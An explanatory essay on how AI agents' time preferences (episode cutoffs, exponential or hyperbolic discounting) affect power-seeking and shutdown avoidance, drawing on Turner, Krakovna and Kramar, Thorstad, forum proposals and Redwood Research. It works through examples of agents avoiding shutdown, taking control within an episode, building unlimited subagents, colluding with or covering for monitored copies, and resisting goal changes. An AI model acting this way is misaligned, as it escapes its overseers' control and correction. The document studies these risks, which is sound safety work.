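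A small example shows what happens in between. The agent can shut down and receive the shutdown state's reward at every later step. Or it can spend one step in a hallway, then stay in the best of nine rooms. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the hallway averages 0.5 and the best of the nine rooms averages 0.9. The probability that shutdown is the better choice is

1 − 0.5(1 − γ) − 0.9γ = 0.5 − 0.4γ

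This is 50% for an agent with no patience, 30% at γ = 0.5 and 10% as γ approaches 1. More patient agents have more reason to keep their options open.

However, γ applies per step, so a value near 1 can still mean a short horizon. If the coin agent acts once a second, a two-minute half-life corresponds to a γ of about 0.994, but the agent cares almost nothing about tomorrow. An agent with a hard cutoff has no constant discount factor. On its last step before the bell, it chooses as though γ were 0, so it sees no value in keeping its options open for later.

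The theorems therefore show what would be optimal for a patient agent, but not whether training produces one. Turner and colleagues limit their results to optimal policies in finite environments, and their suggestion that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the work to many suboptimal decision procedures. That makes the results more relevant to real systems, but it doesn't show how much a trained system cares about what happens after its episode.

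Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, addressed training more directly. They assumed that an agent learns a reward function at random from all those under which its behaviour in training is optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can accept shutdown, which brings a reward once, or go on to states that it can revisit for repeated rewards. Training never reached these states, so shuffling their rewards leaves the agent's training behaviour optimal. If there are nine suitable states to revisit, at least nine times as many of these reward functions favour avoiding shutdown as accepting it.

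A state is suitable only if the discount factor is high enough that repeated visits to it count for more than one immediate visit. If the agent can reach a state in ten steps and then stay there, the factor must be above about 0.82, rising to about 0.97 for a state 100 steps away. As the discount factor rises, more states qualify and a larger share of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions include a learned goal, random selection among compatible goals, a new situation cut off from everything in training, and a high discount factor. We don't know whether an agent trained in short episodes has a high discount factor. If it cares only about what happens before the episode ends, states it could reach only afterward give it no reason to avoid shutdown.

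In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects more broadly that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent could similarly value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could avoid the danger just by offering it. The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as nearly identical and value them alike. But if the agent would treat the whole network much like one shutdown state, he argues,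 counting states doesn't tell us much about whether it would accept shutdown.

His last objection is that an agent maximizes its own rewards, not shuffled versions of them. If it values shutdown most, it will shut down, even if most shuffles would have made it do something else. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. I think these objections show that we shouldn't use the theorems to estimate how likely a trained system is to seek power. They don't undermine the narrower point that an agent benefits from keeping its options open only if it has some concern for the future.

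*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that the theorems generally assume agents that maximize, or were trained to maximize, a discounted sum of separate rewards. According to the paper, the idea that different goals lead to power-seeking should predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A payoff that large could make up for a very small post-episode weight, provided the agent's goal benefits from that much power and its concern lasts long enough for the agent to use it.

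## Whether a sharp cutoff is safer, and whether it lasts

An agent with an exact cutoff gives zero weight to everything that happens after it. This looks like the safest design because no later payoff can tempt the agent, but the agent also has no reason to avoid causing later harm. Suppose developers could choose between a coin agent whose concern stops at the bell and one whose concern halves every two minutes, measured from the present. The calculations about these two agents, and the other worked examples without a named source, are original to this reference.

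Forum writers have proposed both hard cutoffs and smooth decay as safety measures. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* suggests a hard cutoff for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Deceiving people takes time to plan and more time to produce a benefit, so the oracle would place no value on a scheme whose benefits came after the cutoff. It might even describe the scheme to its developers if telling them brought it some benefit sooner.

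*Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* suggests making an AI's concern for the future decay exponentially, by 35% per hour, for use in tests. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips gets a chance to steal enough resources to make ten, after which people will turn it off. If it behaves, people will trust it, and a week later it can turn the Earth into 6 × 10^27 paperclips. A patient AI would behave. At 35% per hour, the later paperclips are worth only 0.00022 of a paperclip now, so the AI steals and reveals that it is misaligned.

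The post admits that this works only if developers can give an AI the goal they choose. It also warns that such an impatient AI might have no reason to improve its own thinking, so the test wouldn't show what a smarter AI would do. One commenter added that people discount the future much less steeply, so developers would eventually remove the steep discounting to get an AI that does what they want.

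### The last minutes

As the boundary approaches, an agent with a cutoff has less and less reason to preserve anything that would be useful later, which is why the hopping robot could dive at its time limit without losing any later reward. The decaying agent has no deadline, but it always cares very little about what happens more than a few minutes ahead. Suppose a machine in the yard makes two coins a minute and will run for at least another hour. The table shows how many coins each agent would have to find inside the machine for breaking it open to be worthwhile.

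| Time of choice | Cutoff at the bell | Concern halving every two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | 20 | 5.8 |
| Minute 5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Minute 9 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Minute 9.9 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

The cutoff agent takes better care of the machine for the first seven minutes, and the decaying agent does after that. Both value the machine at nowhere near the 120 coins it would make in the hour. But developers know when the cutoff agent will become careless, so they can watch it most closely then.

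### Harm that arrives later

A commenter on *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* objected that the AI would be indifferent to every long-term consequence of its actions, not just long-term paperclips. It would carry out a plan that made a few paperclips now and destroyed the universe tomorrow.

That is true of an agent whose concern stops before tomorrow, but it is an exaggeration for the AI whose concern decays smoothly, which still gives a loss 24 hours away about 1/31,000 of full weight. This AI would reject the plan if it expected to lose more than 31,000 times as many paperclips tomorrow as it gained now. For a loss a week away, the ratio is about 10^31, so the objection holds for almost any harm.

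How much protection a tail gives depends on what the agent wants. If it wants people to be healthy, even a thin tail gives it some reason not to poison a reservoir for a small gain today. A tail gives an agent that wants only coins no reason to spare anyone, and some reason to seize resources for later. Developers should therefore prefer an exact cutoff if they distrust the agent's goal and a tail if they trust it.

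A similar view came up in a forum discussion of time-limited agents, where one respondent imagined gradually shortening the horizon of an AI with good goals. At first this would make things worse, because the AI would use up resources for short-term prosperity. Eventually it would become too short-sighted to do much damage, but how short the horizon must be depends on the AI's abilities. A very capable AI might do great damage within hours, so even a horizon of seconds seemed risky to him.

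### Successors and copies

Another commenter on the 35% proposal pointed out that an AI that writes other AIs has little reason to pass on its discount rate. It wouldn't mind creating a patient AI, as long as the new one did the right things in its first five minutes.

An exact cutoff has the same weakness. Suppose the coin agent can finish building a helper with no time limit by minute four, and the helper will gather five coins a minute. Adding a cutoff to the helper takes another minute. The unlimited helper gathers 30 coins before the bell and the limited one 25, so the agent leaves the cutoff out. After the bell, the helper is still in the yard, and its goal of gathering coins never expires.

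The agent won't always choose this way. A helper with no time limit might spend its last minutes before the bell building machines for later. If that would lose more than five coins, the agent has a reason to add the cutoff. The decaying agent faces much the same choice. But when two helpers would do equally well at first, the cutoff agent is indifferent between them, while the decaying agent prefers the one that will keep gathering, because it still cares slightly about later coins.

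The cutoff also helps when developers use copies of a model to monitor each other. Redwood Research expects a model that wants only its own reward to report a misbehaving copy, because covering for the copy would risk that reward for no benefit. A small amount of long-term ambition could change this, particularly if the monitor were confident that developers would never notice the misbehaviour. Such ambition could also lead a model to sabotage later safety work when it was unlikely to be caught.

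Even with an exact cutoff, some agents might act in ways that benefit later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in its own episode and takes 10 points from the agent in the next. An agent that ignores later episodes should press it. But if the agent believes its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, it may treat its own choice as evidence of what the predecessor chose. It would then expect to score −9 if it presses (1 point minus the 10 its predecessor took) and 0 if it doesn't, so it wouldn't press.

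An agent's uncertainty about its place in the sequence can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of them expects to lose by pressing. The post compares this agent to a model that can't tell whether it is in training and behaves deceptively in case it is.

A commenter replied that ordinary policy-gradient training teaches agents not to cooperate in such dilemmas if training includes them. The commenter was less confident about uncertainty over the agent's place, and about the post's requirement that the agent never build or become an agent that reasons differently. The requirement seemed hard to guarantee to the commenter, because long-term values might prevail when a model reasons at length.

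### Taking control before the boundary

A cutoff doesn't protect against anything the agent can finish before it. According to Redwood Research, a model that gets its reward after one short task is unlikely to have enough time to disempower people, but a model that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might have enough time.

Suppose an episode lasts 30 days. The coin agent can earn one coin a day honestly, or spend 20 days taking control of the yard and then collect 100 coins a day. If it values all coins within the episode equally and none after it, taking control brings it 1,000 coins and honest work brings 30. If its concern instead fell by 35% per hour, coins 20 days away would count about 10^−90 as much as coins now, and it would keep working honestly.

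Steep decay is much safer here, but an agent that impatient would be useless for a month-long project. Developers could slow the decay enough for the agent to do the work, but this would also restore much of its reason to take control.

An agent can also gain power without planning far ahead. A commenter on another proposal for impatient AI noted that the same actions might yield both paperclips and power. A series of plans, each covering the next few minutes, could then make both grow exponentially.

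### Fixed windows and chosen deadlines

One proposal on LessWrong would have an AI maximize the money in a bank account for one day and then maximize the probability of shutting itself off, with satellites or space probes keeping the time. A critic replied that this only changes the AI's objective at the deadline, and that ending the world might be the most reliable way to keep anyone from ever turning it back on. The proposer thought this unlikely because there are many simpler ways to make money and shut down.

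Another critic pointed out that the owner would probably run a new copy every day, and that today's copy could set up profitable trades for tomorrow's. Others answered that today's copy would gain nothing from this. That is true of an agent with an exact cutoff, but developers may not end up with one. If they keep whichever program earns the most per day over a hundred days, they will favour programs that help their successors, as in Krueger's experiments with population-based training.

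Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, proposed letting the AI choose its own stopping time T. It would maximize

U(T) − λT

where U(T) is a score, within fixed limits, for the state of the world at time T, and λ is the price of each unit of time. Linsefors didn't want a fixed horizon because developers can't know in advance when further effort will stop bringing much improvement.

For example, let U(T) = 1 − e^(−T/10), with T in minutes, and let λ = 0.01. The AI stops after 23 minutes with a score of 0.90. A fixed limit of ten minutes would have stopped it at 0.63, and a limit of 100 minutes would have kept it working for over an hour more to raise the score from 0.90 to almost 1. The maximum time the AI can work is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores divided by λ, which is 100 minutes here.

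After T, an AI that has any doubt that T has arrived will keep working for the case in which it hasn't, because only that case affects its score. Linsefors expected the AI's behaviour to become stranger as that case became less likely. A commenter added that the AI might create a powerful subagent and then turn itself off almost immediately. Linsefors suggested an extra reward if a person would agree that the AI and all its successors were off at time T, but this relies on the human judgement that a simple time penalty was supposed to avoid.

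A coin agent that keeps running after a hard cutoff has the same problem. At minute 11, it has nothing left to care about unless its clock is wrong, so a one-in-a-million chance that the bell hasn't rung would determine everything it does. The decaying agent would still have new coins to gather, so it would have less reason to act on the chance that its clock is wrong.

### Influence on the past

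Exponential discounting gives earlier times more weight than later ones, even when those times are already past. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent that discounts by 10% per year and gives time travel a 0.1% chance of being possible. After roughly 70 years, the present has about a thousandth of the weight of the starting date, and from then on the agent's best plan in expectation is to search for a way to travel back in time.

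This plan is time-consistent, since the agent would have approved of it at the start. Lattimore and Hutter don't need to consider such cases because an agent in their model can't change past rewards, so its weights on earlier dates make no difference.

Steeper decay brings the problem on sooner. At 35% per hour, the starting date has a thousand times the weight of the present after 16 hours. One commenter thought Armstrong's 0.1% was too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and Armstrong replied that exponential shrinkage would eventually make up the difference. Making up a hundred orders of magnitude takes about 2,200 years at 10% per year, but only 22 days at 35% per hour.

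Another commenter had a better objection, which was that a huge prize doesn't by itself make an hour of searching worthwhile. That depends on how much the hour raises the chance of success, and it might not raise it at all.

Armstrong's remedy is for developers to keep editing the agent's utility function so that past dates have little or no weight, compensating the agent for each change. He notes that the agent could still create subagents to discover time travel and bring resources back to the present. A cap on utility would limit how much they could add. An agent with a hard cutoff doesn't have this problem during the episode, because it gives every earlier moment the same weight as the present.

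### Which agents would change their own preferences

A well-chosen cutoff or decay curve is useful only while the agent keeps it. An agent that can edit its own preferences will judge any edit by its current preferences. If it is time-consistent, it already expects to carry out the plans it favours, so it has nothing to gain from editing its preferences.

An inconsistent agent can gain by changing how it will act later, because it can foresee that it will otherwise abandon its present plan. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* concludes that an AI that discounts hyperbolically would modify itself to stop doing so. Lattimore and Hutter similarly point out that an agent that expects to become short-sighted may benefit from giving something up to commit itself in advance.

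The post treats exponential discounting as the stable alternative, but the agent wouldn't necessarily adopt it. It would want its later selves to give each date the same weight it gives that date today.

| Present concern | Reason to edit it? | What the edit would lock in |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | No | Nothing new |
| Exponential decay | No | Nothing new |
| No time limit | No | Nothing new |
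| Rolling horizon of H steps | Yes | A fixed cutoff H steps after the edit |
| Hyperbolic decay, restarted at each moment | Yes | A single hyperbola that starts at the edit |

An agent with a rolling horizon could therefore turn it into a hard cutoff. The hyperbolic agent would become more patient. With k = 1 per minute, it originally gives a coin one minute away half the weight of an immediate coin. An hour after the edit, it would give a coin one minute away 98% of the weight of an immediate coin.

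*IID vs Myopia* suggests that systems will often modify themselves to be more consistent. It also describes situations in which exponential discounting isn't stable. If someone predicts the agent's choices and bases rewards on the predictions, the agent may want to bind its future choices while leaving its present one free.

Even a consistent agent may do little to protect its preferences. Suppose someone offers the cutoff agent a coin at minute nine to let them remove its time limit at minute ten. The agent accepts because the change affects nothing it cares about.

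Further training might keep the limit in place. In *Partial Agency*, alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that learning tends to produce limits of this kind by default, though he used to assume that agents face immense pressure to lose them. If one part of a network accepts a loss on one question to make the next question easier, other parts benefit without taking the loss and may displace the part that did. A network that contains a single planner could be an exception, since the planner would get the benefit itself. The pressure to keep the limit ends when training does.

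### Whether reflection would remove the limit

Mallen and his co-author raise the possibility that a model that seeks reward only within the current episode might think about its goals and decide that the episode boundary is arbitrary. It might see no important difference between its own episode and others, or come to sympathize with the copies of itself in them.

A consistent agent can recognize that its deadline is arbitrary and still keep it, just as people can recognize that they were born in a particular town by accident and still care about it more than others. Recognizing this would change the agent's goal only if the agent also wanted its goals to be free of arbitrary features. It would then object to a decay rate as much as to a deadline, and would probably end up with no time limit.

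Redwood Research gives two other reasons to expect short-term goals not to last. An AI with a mix of goals has more reason to preserve the long-term ones, and a concept like "reward" offers little guidance in unfamiliar situations, such as deciding what to do with the stars. Redwood adds that an AI may also resist changes to its short-term motives, since those changes have immediate effects too.

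A small tail of long-term concern can also affect decisions more without growing. Redwood Research describes a model that wants influence over how its developers use AI and has secured nearly all the influence it can get in the near term. Its slight concern for later influence might then guide more of its decisions. If a model has already achieved 99.9% of what it wants in the short term, only 0.001 of its short-term utility is still at stake, so a long-term goal with a weight of 0.01 can outweigh it. This can't happen with an exact cutoff, because later outcomes have zero weight however satisfied the agent is.

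Carlsmith doubts that human reflection tells us much about AI systems, and also questions whether models will need to reflect on their goals at all. People can do demanding intellectual work without this kind of reflection, and it isn't clear that even harder work would require it. A model that did reflect might still keep short-term goals if most of its existing impulses concerned things within the episode.

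### Small steps toward later reward

A model's goals could also shift slightly toward later reward without any reflection by the model. Mallen and his co-author argue that such shifts meet little resistance. The shifts might happen after developers have finished most of their evaluations.

The earlier example with in-episode reward 1 − x² and later outcome x shows how far small steps could go. If the agent's post-episode weight jumped from 0 to 1, its new choices would be worse by 0.25 according to its old preferences, so it would have a reason to resist. Now suppose the weight rises in steps of size δ, and the agent judges each step by the weight it has already reached. The loss at each step is

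δ²/4

With 100 steps of 0.01, each loss is 0.000025 and the total is 0.0025. With 1,000 steps of 0.001, the total is 0.00025. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence might object to where it led. But if the steps are spread over many episodes, an agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to object to what later copies will want.

This shows that the agent would resist little, but not that its goals would drift in this direction. Random changes could just as easily lower the weight again, and Mallen and his co-author note that continued training on interacting episodes might reinforce the narrower goal.

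Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how a rare change in one copy of a model could spread to others. The copy might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it an ambitious task. It could then pass the goal on through shared memory, notes or further training. A copy with only short-term goals has no similar reason to spread them. The post compares this to a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and attributes that behavior to a chance character trait that spread.

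Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for a company's internally deployed models to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though it thinks all such routes are currently unlikely. If Redwood is right, developers can't rely on a test of the model's time horizon at the start of deployment. They would have to repeat the test during deployment, on copies that have read what earlier copies wrote.
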